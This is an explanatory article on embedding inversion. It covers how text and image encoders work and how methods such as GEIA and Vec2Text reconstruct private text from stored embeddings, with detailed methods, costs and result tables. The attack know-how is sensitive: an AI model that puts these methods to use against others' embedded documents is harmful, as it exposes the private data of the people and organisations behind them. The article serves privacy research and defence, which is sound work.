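# Embedding inversion as evidence of how much information learned embeddings retain

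## What is an embedding, and why was it expected to hide its input?

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a neural network called an encoder computes from a text or an image. Search engines, recommendation systems and chatbots that look up a company's documents rely on embeddings because encoders give inputs with similar meanings nearby vectors. To find passages relevant to a question, a program embeds the question and retrieves the passages whose vectors are nearest to it. Embedding inversion reconstructs the original text or image from its embedding. Security researchers study it because many organisations store embeddings of private documents. It is also a way to study how much information about an input a neural network's representation retains.

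### From input to vector

A text encoder splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector. The network's layers then repeatedly update these vectors with information from the surrounding tokens, so "bank" gets different vectors in a text about rivers and a text about loans. *Do text embeddings perfectly encode text?*, a 2024 article by Jack Morris in The Gradient, describes the last step as averaging all the token vectors into one. The length of this pooled embedding depends on the encoder and not on the text, so a five-word query and a full paragraph get embeddings of the same length. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) lists 768 numbers for the openly available GTR-base, 1,024 for Mistral's mistral-embed and 1,536 for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small.

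Vision Transformers, a common type of image encoder, cut a picture into small squares, or patches, and treat these much as a text encoder treats tokens. Many applications keep the whole grid of patch vectors instead of pooling them into one. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into squares of 14 by 14 pixels, yields 256 patches. At 1,280 numbers per patch, the width of the "Huge" Vision Transformer, the grid holds 327,680 numbers, more than twice the 150,528 colour values in the picture itself. A single pooled vector holds 1,280 numbers, less than one per cent of the number of colour values. The intuition that an embedding must drastically compress its input is therefore reasonable for pooled vectors but a poor fit for patch grids.

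Pooling can also lose word order. An average doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so a pooled vector retains word order and layout only to the extent that earlier layers encoded them in the individual token vectors. Transformers can do this because they receive position information at the input. Recovering a text from its token vectors is therefore a different problem from recovering it from one pooled vector. *ctELM* (Ondov, Chang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two in its review of earlier inversion work.

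### How encoders learn without reconstructing

Most modern text encoders learn by contrast. The training data consist of related pairs, such as a question and a passage that answers it. For a batch of $N$ pairs with embeddings $a_i$ and $b_i$, a typical loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii})}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(s_{ik})}, \qquad s_{ik} = \alpha\, a_i^{\top} b_k,$$

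where $\alpha$ is a scaling factor. The loss falls when each $a_i$ lies closer to its own partner than to the other candidates in the batch. No term rewards the encoder for making the wording recoverable. But no term asks it to remove the wording either, and a detail that leaves the similarities undisturbed costs nothing to keep.

CLIP, a widely used OpenAI model, applies the same idea to images and text. Its image encoder and text encoder train together to match each picture with its own caption. *Semantic Leakage from Image Embeddings* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that CLIP was trained on 400 million such pairs.

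Self-supervised image encoders are trained without captions. In the invariance-based family, which includes DINO, training creates two or more altered views of each picture by cropping, rescaling or shifting its colours, and the encoder must give those views similar embeddings. An encoder could do this by producing the same vector for every picture, a failure called collapse, so these methods add a countermeasure, such as a loss term that pushes the embeddings of different pictures apart. This training penalises embeddings that track details the alterations change, such as exact colour when colours are shifted at random.

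A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) hides parts of the input and predicts their embeddings. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture*, the paper in which *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023) introduced the image version I-JEPA, sets this up with three networks. A target encoder processes the full picture and produces patch vectors, from which the program picks four blocks. A context encoder processes one large part of the picture with those blocks cut out. A predictor then estimates the missing patch vectors from the context and their positions, and the loss is the squared distance between estimate and target:

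$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j\in B_i}\left\lVert \hat{s}_{y_j}-s_{y_j}\right\rVert_2^2,$$

with $M$ blocks and $B_i$ the patches in block $i$. The target encoder's weights follow a running average of the context encoder's, which helps to prevent collapse.

None of these procedures compares a reconstruction with the original input, unlike masked autoencoders, which also hide patches but have to restore the pixels. The distinction is less clear for text. GTR-base was built from T5, a language model trained to restore missing spans of text, and many other text encoders have similar origins. Such encoders count as decoder-free only for the stage of training that shapes the pooled vector.

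### Two reasons to expect that detail is gone

People who build systems with embeddings tend to expect them to keep their input private. Elaasar and Lopes describe an implicit assumption that embeddings are "privacy-preserving by construction", since they keep meaning and drop surface form. Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, report that the field has traditionally regarded sending embeddings instead of text as more private, and Chen and colleagues report the same belief about images. All of them argue against the belief, so their papers are not ideal evidence of how widely or firmly people hold it.

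Researchers and companies that use embeddings have also made privacy claims themselves, some of them more cautious. *Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning for Collaborative Data Sharing via Auto-encoder Latent Space Embeddings* (Quintero Ossa, Solano and colleagues, 2022) proposed that organisations share embeddings so that the original data stay private. It used an autoencoder, which is an odd choice for this purpose because an autoencoder is trained to let a decoder recover its input. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, embeds chunks of its users' code to make it searchable. In *安全*, the Chinese edition of its security page, Cursor promises that it stores no plaintext code on its servers or in its vector database for users in privacy mode. A customer in the forum thread *Concerns about Privacy Mode and Data Storage* quoted the privacy policy of the time, which distinguished embeddings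 from code by saying that embeddings might stay in the database "but none of your code is". In the English version of the security page, quoted by Simon Willison (2025), Cursor called reversing embeddings "somewhat difficult" and conceded that an intruder could still learn things about the indexed code.

The practice extends beyond software companies. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) describe data owners sending embeddings, but never the text, to hosted vector databases. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) mentions public releases of chest X-ray embeddings.

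One reason to expect an embedding to hide its input is its size. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Inference for Rich User Data on The Cloud* (2017) held that reducing the number of dimensions can improve privacy by itself. The Gradient adds the data processing inequality, a principle from signal processing which states that a function of an input can preserve or lose information about it but cannot add any. Common network layers do lose some, for example by setting every negative number to zero. These arguments are sound, but they leave open which information is lost. A network could lose a great deal and still give different embeddings to any two sentences that a person might plausibly write.

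Some experimental evidence also supports this expectation. *Enabling Federated Inference via Unsupervised Consensus Embedding* (2026) reports an attempt to reconstruct small photographs from shared representations. None of the reconstructions clearly revealed what the original picture showed. The paper limits this finding to its own set-up, and a better attack might still work.

Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms, no longer assumes that embeddings hide their input. Hussain (2026), in *How Harvey Secures Embeddings at Scale*, contrasts embeddings with cryptographic hashes, short codes that specialists spent decades designing to resist reversal. Embeddings are built to expose the structure that a hash is meant to erase. This seems the right objection to any claim that embeddings are safe by design, although it does not establish how much an attacker can recover. For years, few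 people checked, and *Information Leakage in Embedding Models* (2020) noted that embedding models were largely missing from research on the privacy of machine learning.

Researchers who train encoders have a different reason to expect embeddings to lack detail. They want an abstract representation, one that captures that a picture shows a dog on grass but leaves out the individual blades. The I-JEPA paper argues that predicting embeddings "potentially" eliminates unnecessary pixel-level detail and so produces more semantic features. Its main evidence is that a simple linear classifier on top of the frozen encoder reaches 79.3% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, against 77.2% for a masked autoencoder of the same size. This test measures how easily a classifier can identify the category, not whether the vectors still contain the blades of grass. The same paper reports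 that I-JEPA beats invariance-based encoders at counting objects and predicting depth, tasks for which spatial detail is useful.

### The inversion problem

Inversion puts both expectations to a direct test. Morris and colleagues write the encoder as a function $\phi$ from texts to vectors of $d$ numbers. Given only the embedding $e = \phi(x)$ of an unknown text $x$, the task is to find

$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_{x'} \cos\big(\phi(x'), e\big),$$

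the candidate text $x'$ whose own embedding points most nearly in the direction of $e$. Nobody can try every candidate. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are about $10^{144}$ possible texts of 32 tokens. Morris and colleagues therefore train a decoder, a second network that takes the vector and generates a likely text, and their method Vec2Text then corrects that first guess in several rounds. The decoder also absorbs from its training data what texts usually look like, so its output reflects this prior as well as the vector.

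The formula defines success by the candidate's vector, while Seputis and colleagues define it by the text, so that $\hat{x}$ should approximately equal $x$. These definitions can give different results if an encoder gives two different texts the same embedding. The search could then return either text, and no decoder could do better than guess between them. Morris and colleagues treat such collisions as rare enough to ignore, and The Gradient reports that none occurred in their experiments. The definition also applies to images, with pixels in place of tokens.

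The difficulty also depends on what the inverter has besides $e$:

- It may have nothing else. Hussain cites work by Jha and colleagues that translates embeddings from one encoder's space to another's with no paired data and no access to the encoder.
- It may have paired examples, meaning texts or images together with their embeddings from the same encoder. These are enough to train a decoder. Chen and colleagues describe their image attack as working without the encoder, yet it belongs here, because it fits a matrix that maps the victim's vectors onto the attacker's and needs both vectors for a sample of images to do so.
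- It may be able to query the encoder, submitting any text and receiving the embedding. Morris and colleagues and Elaasar and Lopes both assume this. Queries also produce pairs cheaply: at 2023 prices, embedding five million passages of 70 tokens cost $35.
- It may hold the encoder's weights, and can then calculate how a small change to the input would move the vector. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) describes an early attack that used such gradients to bring a dummy embedding into line with the observed one.

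Attackers now need less data and less access to the encoder than they did. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) lists methods that work from a few pairs or from none, and *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes one for attackers who can neither query the encoder nor collect many pairs. These weak attackers are the interesting case for security, but it makes more sense to study what a vector retains by giving the inverter full access to the encoder and plenty of pairs. If an inverter with little access fails, the detail may be gone, or the inverter may have been unable to recover it.

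### Measuring a reconstruction

The examples for exact match, BLEU and token F1 use the original text "the nurse called the doctor" and the reconstruction "the doctor called the nurse". The BERTScore example instead replaces one word of the original.

| Measure | What it computes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Share of inputs reconstructed without error | The swapped sentence counts as a failure |
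| BLEU | Overlap in runs of one to four words, from 0 to 100 | All five words and three of four word pairs match, but no run of three does, so the unsmoothed score is 0 |
| Token F1 | Overlap in tokens regardless of order, from 0 to 100 | The swapped sentence scores 100 |
| BERTScore | Similarity of the words' context-dependent vectors, from a separate language model | "Physician" for "doctor" costs little here but lowers token F1 to 80 |
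| Cosine similarity | Cosine of the angle between the original's embedding and the reconstruction's | The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) score 0.71 |
| PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) | $10\log_{10}(\text{MAX}^2/\text{MSE})$ in decibels, from the highest possible pixel value and the mean squared pixel error | On a scale from 0 to 1, a root-mean-square error of 0.1 gives 20 dB |
| SSIM (structural similarity) | Agreement in brightness, contrast and pattern within small windows | A perfect copy scores 1 |

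Exact-match scores need a stated rule for what counts as a match. Morris and colleagues count perfect matches, while Elaasar and Lopes ignore capital letters and surrounding spaces, so "Call Dr Lee" and "call dr lee" match only under Elaasar and Lopes's rule. Elaasar and Lopes also warn that a high BERTScore does not show that names or numbers were recovered, and those are often what an attacker wants. Shifting a finely textured picture by a few pixels can sharply lower its PSNR even though a viewer notices nothing. In the failed attack on small photographs, the root-mean-square error was 0.20 to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is equivalent to a PSNR of 13 to 14 dB, and SSIM stayed below 0.17.

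Whether an inversion looks successful can depend on the measure. When Morris and colleagues used their decoder to reconstruct 32-token Wikipedia passages in a single attempt, the results reached a cosine similarity of 0.91, a token F1 of 67 and a BLEU score of 31.9, but none matched the original passage exactly.

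## How can a sentence be rebuilt from a single vector?

The first methods for inverting text embeddings recovered some of a sentence's words but not their order. A later method generated whole sentences in one pass, often getting the topic right but the details wrong. Vec2Text revises its output for up to 50 rounds, each time embedding the current text and comparing the result with the target embedding. In its best setting, it recovers 92% of 32-token passages exactly.

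### Words without their order

In *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, Song and Raghunathan tried to recover only the set of words in a sentence and left recovering the exact sequence as an open problem. They embedded 100,000 sentences from books with four encoders. They had trained two of these themselves, and the other two were BERT and ALBERT, pre-trained language models whose token vectors they averaged into one vector per sentence.

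Their first method suits an attacker who holds the encoder's weights. Such an attacker would like to change the input little by little until its embedding matches the target, but nothing lies halfway between "dog" and "cat". Song and Raghunathan therefore filled each position $i$ with a blend of all the words in the vocabulary,

$$\hat{v}_i = V^{\top}\,\mathrm{softmax}(z_i/T),$$

where $V$ holds the word vectors, $z_i$ holds one adjustable score per word, and a low temperature $T$ puts most of the weight on the highest-scoring words. The program adjusts the scores to bring the embedding of the blended sentence closer to the target, then takes the top word at each position. On one of the encoders they had trained, an LSTM (an older type of network that processes a text word by word), this reached an F1 score of 57. On BERT it scored 0.9 and on ALBERT 3.1.

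A second method recovered more of the words from the same deep-encoder embeddings. Song and Raghunathan fitted a linear map from the final embedding back to the average of the sentence's word vectors before the network's first layer. They then searched for a few words whose weighted vectors add up to that average. The score rose to 50 for BERT and 62 for ALBERT, so the first method failed because of its search and not because the information was missing.

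An attacker who can only query the encoder has to learn from examples, so Song and Raghunathan trained networks to predict a sentence's words from its embedding. One version predicted separately for each word in the vocabulary whether the sentence contained it. On the LSTM's embeddings, 91% of its predictions were correct, but they covered only 39% of the words. Another version, multi-set prediction, chose words one at a time, based partly on the words it had already chosen. It scored between 55 and 74 across the four encoders, and lost only two to five points when its training sentences came from Wikipedia instead of books.

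These reconstructions were less useful than their scores suggest. Li, Xu and Song (2023), in *Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect*, ran both versions on five other encoders and found that most of the predicted words were fillers such as "the" and "I". Each version recovered less than 3% of the named entities, such as people and places. Even a complete set of words would not include their order, so a reader could not tell whether the nurse called the doctor or the doctor called the nurse.

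### The embedding as a first token

Li and colleagues proposed a method that generates text, which they called GEIA, for generative embedding inversion attack. It uses GPT-2, an OpenAI language model that normally turns each token of a text into a vector and predicts the next token from the vectors so far. GEIA puts the sentence embedding where the first token's vector would go, with one linear layer in between if the lengths differ, and GPT-2 continues from there. For a sentence $x$ with tokens $w_0, w_1, \dots$, training minimises

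$$-\sum_i \log p\big(w_i \mid \phi(x), w_0, \dots, w_{i-1}\big),$$

which is the usual loss of a language model with the embedding $\phi(x)$ added to the context. The encoder stays frozen throughout.

In one test sentence, the speaker loves playing the cello and finds it relaxing. Li and colleagues embedded the sentence with five encoders and inverted each embedding. All five reconstructions kept the love of playing and the relaxation, but only two named the cello. Of the other three, two named the violin and one the clarinet. When they inverted embeddings of a question about the population of Fresno in 2010, all five reconstructions kept the year, but only one kept the city.

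To test how much GPT-2 could do without the embedding, Li and colleagues fine-tuned another copy on the same chat data and gave it the first token of each sentence and the preceding conversation. It achieved a BLEU score of 2.8, compared with 16 to 23 for GEIA, so familiarity with how people chat explains only a small part of GEIA's result. Pre-training on general text had no consistent effect. With embeddings from the encoder Sentence-T5, a GPT-2 decoder that started from random weights reproduced 19% of the chat sentences exactly, while a pre-trained one reproduced 14%. A T5 decoder did better with pre-training, reproducing 17% compared with 7% from random weights.

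Tragoudaras, Aslanidis and colleagues (2025) later repeated GEIA's main experiments in *Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks* and obtained almost the same figures. But in another later paper, Morris and colleagues used a GPT-2 decoder like GEIA's as a baseline for Vec2Text, and it did very badly.

| Who ran it | Test texts | Token F1 | BLEU | Exact match |
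|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Chat sentences, 12 words on average | 53–63 | 16–23 | 13–19% |
| Li and colleagues | Wikipedia-based sentences and questions, 18 words on average | 34–37 | 4–5 | under 1% |
| Tragoudaras and colleagues | The same chat sentences | 53–63 | 16–23 | – |
| Tragoudaras and colleagues | The same Wikipedia-based texts | 32–36 | – | – |
| Morris and colleagues | Wikipedia passages, 32 tokens | 47 | 1.0 | 0% |

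(The ranges cover five encoders. Li and colleagues removed punctuation before they counted exact matches, and their text gives "approximately 10%" for the chat sentences where their table has 13 to 19%.)

Seputis and colleagues cite the score of 1.0 as one reason Vec2Text's results looked surprising enough to check. Most of the gap between that score and the ones Li and colleagues reported for GEIA seems to come from the texts. Li and colleagues trained and tested on short sentences from the same chat collection, where many sentences resemble one another. Their BLEU score fell to 4 or 5 on Wikipedia-based texts, and the passages that Morris and colleagues used were even longer. The token F1 of 47 is higher than the one Li and colleagues reported on Wikipedia-based text. The decoder found many of the right words but seldom put four of them in the right order.

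The texts cannot explain the whole gap, though. Vec2Text's first decoder also generates text in one pass from the vector alone, and it scored 31.9 on the same passages. Morris and colleagues do not discuss this gap. Their decoder started from a different language model and received the vector in a different form, and either difference could matter.

Tragoudaras and colleagues also found that the older word-prediction methods did better than Li and colleagues had reported. On the chat sentences, multi-set prediction scored an F1 of 50 to 57 instead of 36 to 41. On the Wikipedia-based texts, it beat GEIA for all five encoders. They noticed that the published code set up these baselines differently from the paper's description, which may explain the higher scores. GEIA's advantage is in recovering named entities. In the repeat experiments, it found 26 to 51% of those in the chat sentences, while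 multi-set prediction found less than 2%.

### Guess, embed, compare, correct

Vec2Text divides the work between two decoders, both of which start from T5-base, a version of the language model T5 with about 220 million parameters. The first turns the target embedding into a text. The second, called the corrector, revises a text that already exists. The procedure has four steps:

1. The first decoder turns the target embedding $e$ into a guess $x^{(0)}$.
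2. The program submits the guess to the encoder and receives its embedding, $\hat{e}^{(0)} = \phi(x^{(0)})$.
3. The corrector takes the target embedding, the guess's embedding, the difference between them and the words of the guess, and generates a new text $x^{(1)}$.
4. The program embeds the new text and goes back to step 3, up to a set number of rounds.

GEIA has no equivalent of step 2, because it generates a sentence without comparing that sentence's embedding with the target. Song and Raghunathan's gradient method did compare embeddings, but it needed the encoder's weights. Vec2Text needs only the encoder's outputs, so it also works on commercial encoders accessed through a paid interface.

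T5 expects a sequence of vectors, one per token, and an embedding is a single vector that may have a different length. A small network therefore converts one into the other:

$$\mathrm{EmbToSeq}(e) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 e).$$

Here $W_1$ and $W_2$ are matrices of learned weights and $\sigma$ is a non-linear function. For GTR-base, $W_1$ maps the 768 numbers of the embedding to another 768, and $W_2$ maps these to 12,288. The program splits the result into 16 vectors of 768 numbers each, the width of T5-base, and each vector takes the place of one token. These 12,288 numbers hold no more information about the text than the embedding did, but they let T5 draw on the embedding at 16 positions, where GPT-2 in GEIA has one. Morris and colleagues chose 16 because preliminary experiments showed diminishing returns beyond that.

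The corrector uses three such networks, one for each vector, and its full input is

$$\big[\mathrm{EmbToSeq}_1(e),\ \mathrm{EmbToSeq}_2(\hat{e}^{(t)}),\ \mathrm{EmbToSeq}_3(e-\hat{e}^{(t)}),\ w_1,\dots,w_n\big],$$

where $w_1,\dots,w_n$ are the word vectors of the current guess. For a guess of 32 tokens that makes $3 \times 16 + 32 = 80$ positions. The difference $e-\hat{e}^{(t)}$ is redundant in principle, since the corrector could work it out from the other two vectors. But it is the most direct evidence of what is wrong with the guess. If a guess has the right sentence with the wrong year, the two embeddings differ only by whatever the year contributes, and the corrector has to learn which edits go with which differences.

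### Training on first guesses only

Morris and colleagues trained the first decoder on pairs of texts and embeddings to maximize the probability of the true text given its embedding. For GTR-base, they used five million Wikipedia passages, cut off at 32 tokens. They then ran this decoder over its training texts, embedded the guesses, and trained the corrector to produce the original text from each guess and its embedding. Both models use the standard language-model loss, which rewards predicting the correct next token.

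The corrector thus learns to get from a first guess to the original in one step. It never trains on its own corrections, yet at test time it has to revise them repeatedly. This could easily have failed, because networks often do poorly on inputs unlike their training data. Morris and colleagues suggest that it works because first guesses vary so much in quality. The guesses have an average cosine similarity of 0.924 to the target, but some are much closer and others much further away. A text from the tenth round may therefore resemble an unusually good first guess.

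None of this needs unusual equipment. Morris and colleagues trained their slowest model in about two days on four graphics cards. Elaasar and Lopes trained Vec2Text for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small on five cards, which took about 13 hours for the first decoder and 48 for the corrector. They also needed 192 gigabytes of disk space to store the guesses.

### Searching over whole texts

In the simplest version, the corrector produces one new text per round, choosing the likeliest token at each point. In formal terms the probability of the next text is a sum over every possible current text:

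$$p(x^{(t+1)} \mid e) = \sum_{x^{(t)}} p(x^{(t)} \mid e)\; p\big(x^{(t+1)} \mid e, x^{(t)}, \hat{e}^{(t)}\big).$$

Nobody can compute this sum, and following a single text keeps only one term of it. Morris and colleagues get a better approximation by keeping several texts at once, a method they call sequence-level beam search. With a beam of width $b$, the program holds $b$ candidate texts, asks the corrector for $b$ revisions of each, embeds all the results and keeps the $b$ different texts whose embeddings are closest to the target. It accepts a new text only if the text's embedding is closer to the target than the previous round's was.

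Here, beam search ranks candidates by how close their embeddings are to the target embedding, whereas ordinary beam search in a language model ranks them by the probability the model assigns them. A clumsy or unlikely text can therefore rank first if its embedding is closest. If the cosine similarity reaches exactly 1, the candidate is almost certainly the original text, so the attacker can tell when to stop without ever having seen it.

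The widest beam in the paper is 8, which produces up to 64 texts per round and up to 3,200 over 50 rounds. Embedding 3,200 texts of 32 tokens each would have cost about one cent at OpenAI's 2023 price of \$0.0001 per thousand tokens. So once someone has trained the two decoders, inverting another embedding costs very little.

### One passage, round by round

Morris and colleagues illustrate the process with a sentence that gives the birth date, birthplace and profession of the German artist Nabo Gass. They count the first guess as round 1, so the corrector acts three times in four rounds.

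| Round | Cosine similarity | Date of birth | Place of birth | Profession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 25 August, 1954 | Ebingen | German painter and glass artist |
| 1 | 0.85 | 11 August 1974 | Erlangen | artist |
| 2 | 0.99 | 18 August 1954 | Egeland | German painter and glass artist |
| 3 | 0.99 | 25 August 1954 | Ebingen | German painter and glass artist |
| 4 | 1.00 | 25 August, 1954 | Ebingen | German painter and glass artist |

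The first guess has the unusual name, the month and the country right. The other details are wrong but of the right kind, such as a different year and a different German town that also begins with E. The first correction fixes the year and the profession but replaces the wrong town with another wrong one. The second fixes the day and the town, and the third adds the comma after "August", the only remaining error.

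Round 2 in this example has the wrong birthday and the wrong town, and round 3 lacks a comma, yet both have a cosine similarity of 0.99 to the target. Allowing for rounding, both are about 8 degrees from the target, compared with about 32 degrees for the first guess. Some of the details that matter most to a reader or a data thief therefore barely change the vector, though they must change it enough for the search to find them. A single example chosen by the researchers cannot show how often the method succeeds, so their averages matter more.

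### How much text comes back

The main results come from test passages of the same kind as the training passages. For GTR-base, these came from Wikipedia. For text-embedding-ada-002, the OpenAI encoder in the study, they came from MS MARCO, a large collection of web passages. Morris and colleagues trained two pairs of decoders for the OpenAI encoder, one for texts of up to 32 tokens and the other for texts of up to 128.

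| Encoder and average length | Procedure | BLEU | Token F1 | Exact match | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base, 32 tokens | First guess | 31.9 | 67 | 0.0% | 0.91 |
| | 1 correction | 50.7 | 80 | 0.0% | 0.96 |
| | 20 corrections | 83.9 | 96 | 40.2% | 0.99 |
| | 50 corrections | 85.4 | 97 | 40.6% | 0.99 |
| | 50 corrections with beam search | 97.3 | 99 | 92.0% | 0.99 |
| ada-002, 32 tokens | First guess | 26.2 | 61 | 0.0% | 0.94 |
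| | 1 correction | 44.1 | 77 | 5.2% | 0.96 |
| | 20 corrections | 61.9 | 87 | 15.0% | 0.98 |
| | 50 corrections | 62.3 | 87 | 14.8% | 0.98 |
| | 50 corrections with beam search | 83.4 | 96 | 60.9% | 0.99 |
| ada-002, 81 tokens | First guess | 17.0 | 54 | 0.6% | 0.95 |
| | 1 correction | 29.9 | 68 | 1.4% | 0.97 |
| | 20 corrections | 43.1 | 78 | 3.2% | 0.99 |
| | 50 corrections | 44.4 | 78 | 3.4% | 0.99 |
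| | 50 corrections with beam search | 55.0 | 84 | 8.0% | 0.99 |

The 92% in Morris and colleagues' abstract is the best of these fifteen results. All five procedures for GTR-base worked from vectors containing the same information, but they recovered anywhere from none to nearly all of the passages. Anyone who had stopped at the first guess would have concluded that GTR-base keeps the gist of a passage but not its wording.

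Going from 20 to 50 rounds of correction hardly changes the share of exact matches, and slightly lowers it for the shorter ada-002 texts. Adding beam search at 50 rounds more than doubles the share for GTR-base and quadruples it for the shorter ada-002 texts. Without beam search, the corrector probably gets stuck on a nearly correct text when its top-ranked revision is no closer to the original. Beam search keeps several candidates, so one of the others can still lead to the original.

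Morris and colleagues tested whether the gains came simply from making more attempts. They had the first decoder produce many texts for each GTR-base embedding and kept the text whose embedding was closest to the target. Exact matches rose from 0% to 1% with beam search and stayed at 0% with random sampling, so repeated guessing is not enough without correction.

For ada-002, exact matches fall from 60.9% to 8.0% as the average length rises from 32 to 81 tokens. This drop is larger than the extra chances for error in a longer text would explain. If errors were independent across tokens, 60.9% at 32 tokens would imply about 98.5% accuracy per token, which would give roughly 28% exact matches at 81 tokens. The actual 8.0% is less than a third of that, so individual tokens must also be harder to recover from a longer text. The reason may be that more tokens share a vector of fixed size, but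 the longer texts also had their own decoders, which may have been weaker. The reconstructions at 81 tokens still have a token F1 of 84.

The table doesn't show that GTR-base retains more than ada-002, because the two encoders had different test passages and different training data for their decoders. Elaasar and Lopes trained Vec2Text on the same MS MARCO passages for all their encoders and tested it on the same short texts, and there an OpenAI encoder came out ahead of GTR-base. On general instructions of 60 to 80 characters, they recovered 24.5% exactly from text-embedding-3-small, 18.5% from mistral-embed and 11.1% from GTR-base. These rates are much lower than 92% partly because Elaasar and Lopes allowed at most five corrections and no beam search over whole texts. They also trained for only two passes through the data, while Morris and colleagues made a hundred.

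Seputis and colleagues have since reproduced the main results with the released models, apart from small discrepancies. The success rate varies widely on other kinds of text.

### What the encoder's feedback contributes

Morris and colleagues tested the value of step 2 by training a second corrector without it. This corrector still received the target embedding and the text of the current guess, and it could still revise the guess over many rounds. But it did not receive the guess's embedding, so it had no measure of how far off the guess was or in which direction. After 50 rounds without beam search, it had 4.2% of the 32-token passages exactly right, while the corrector with step 2 had risen from 1.5% to 52.0%.

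This feedback adds precise information about the encoder but none about the original text. The encoder's output depends only on the guess, which came from the target embedding and what the decoders had learned in training. A one-pass decoder must have learned the encoder's behaviour well enough to run it backwards. With feedback, the decoder can propose a text and use the encoder to check whether it fits. Checking an answer is often much easier than producing one, and the gap between 4.2% and 52.0% suggests that this is true here.

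Another experiment replaced the first guess. Morris and colleagues started the corrector from four different texts and let it run for 20 rounds on 32-token Wikipedia passages:

| Starting text | Exact match |
|---|---|
| Random tokens | 50.0% |
| The word "the" 32 times | 49.8% |
| An unrelated sentence about a motorcycle | 52.0% |
| The first decoder's guess | 51.6% |

The starting guess makes almost no difference, even if it consists of random tokens. This is surprising because the corrector was trained only on the first decoder's guesses, which look nothing like random tokens. Morris and colleagues conclude that the corrector can ignore an unhelpful guess and work from the target embedding, which is also part of its input. Its first correction then is, in effect, a new first guess. The first decoder is still needed to produce the corrector's training data, but an attacker with a trained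 corrector could do without it.

These experiments report higher exact-match rates than the main results, and the paper does not explain why. Without beam search, the main results give 40.2% exact matches after 20 corrections and 40.6% after 50. The starting-point experiment gives 51.6% after 20, and the feedback experiment gives 52.0% after 50. All of these results concern GTR-base or 32-token Wikipedia passages. The starting values also differ, at 0.0% in the main results and 1.5% in the feedback experiment, so the two probably used different models or test passages.

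Seputis and colleagues, who examined the published code, suggest why the two sets of figures might differ. Morris and colleagues never released some of the trained models they used, left many settings undocumented, and tested on samples of 90 to 1,000 texts. Chance would rarely produce a gap of more than four or five points between two samples of 1,000, but a gap of eleven points between two samples of 90 would not be unusual. Comparisons within each experiment are safer than comparisons between them, and a contrast as large as 4.2% against 52.0% holds whichever set of figures is right.

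### When a closer vector means a closer text

Vec2Text searches for text whose embedding matches a target vector, so it can work only if getting closer to the vector also brings the text closer to the original. To check this, Morris and colleagues compared cosine similarity to the target vector with BLEU score for 1,000 reconstructions of Wikipedia passages. The two were strongly correlated, and hardly any reconstruction had a high cosine similarity but a low BLEU score. They infer that a search that got closer to the target vectors would recover more of the text.

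Cosine similarity is a useful guide to reconstruction quality only at fine resolution. In the main results, reconstructions whose average cosine similarities round to 0.99 have BLEU scores from 43.1 to 97.3. Much of the exact wording therefore depends on differences of 0.01 or less, which may help explain why a little random noise in the vector can damage a reconstruction so much. The values also aren't comparable between encoders. First guesses for ada-002 had a higher cosine similarity to their targets than those for GTR-base (0.94 versus 0.91), but the text was worse.

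The correlation also describes only the texts that Vec2Text generates, which resemble the ordinary passages its two decoders were trained on. A close match between vectors does not guarantee a close match between texts. Morris and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers deliberately constructed pairs of texts with similar embeddings and no words in common. They suggest that their own experiments had no such collisions either because ordinary passages do not collide or because the decoders learned during training not to output texts that do. If the decoders did learn this, Vec2Text's success depends partly on the original text resembling the training passages.

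## Which texts are recovered, and which are not?

Vec2Text works best on short passages that resemble its training texts. With GTR-base embeddings of 32-token texts, it reproduces 92% of Wikipedia passages exactly but only 26% of clinical notes. On news articles cut to 128 tokens, it recovers about half of the words and little of the phrasing. Length and unfamiliar material both lower the scores, and their effects are hard to separate because the two often occur together. It is even harder to tell whether the encoder failed to preserve the missing detail or the decoder failed to recover it.

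### From short questions to news articles

Morris and colleagues tested Vec2Text on BEIR, a set of text collections that researchers normally use to compare search engines. Seputis and colleagues worked out from the published code and logs that this test used the pair of decoders for ada-002 embeddings of texts up to 128 tokens, with 50 rounds of correction and a beam width of 8. They repeated the test on nine of the 19 collections, using 200 texts from each. The decoders had been trained on MS MARCO, so only the other collections were new to them.

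| Collection | Kind of text | Average tokens | BLEU, first guess | BLEU, Vec2Text | BLEU, Vec2Text, repeated by Seputis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | Questions from a website | 15.7 | 36.2 | 95.5 | 95.1 |
| Signal-1M | Tweets | 23.7 | 13.2 | 80.7 | 57.7 |
| MS MARCO | Web passages | 72.1 | 15.5 | 59.6 | 58.1 |
| Climate-FEVER | Wikipedia | 73.4 | 12.8 | 44.9 | 54.8 |
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia | 94.7 | 11.0 | 32.7 | 14.7 |
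| Robust04 | News | 127.3 | 4.9 | 15.5 | 14.8 |
| BioASQ | Biomedical abstracts | 127.4 | 5.3 | 22.8 | 8.6 |
| SciFact | Scientific abstracts | 127.4 | 4.9 | 16.6 | 9.1 |
| TREC-News | News | 128.0 | 4.9 | 14.5 | 7.9 |

Morris and colleagues recovered 66% of the Quora questions exactly. The TREC-News reconstructions were the least accurate, with a token F1 of 51.5, so a reader would learn what an article was about and see many of its words, but could not quote from it. Even the long reconstructions were usually within three tokens of the original length.

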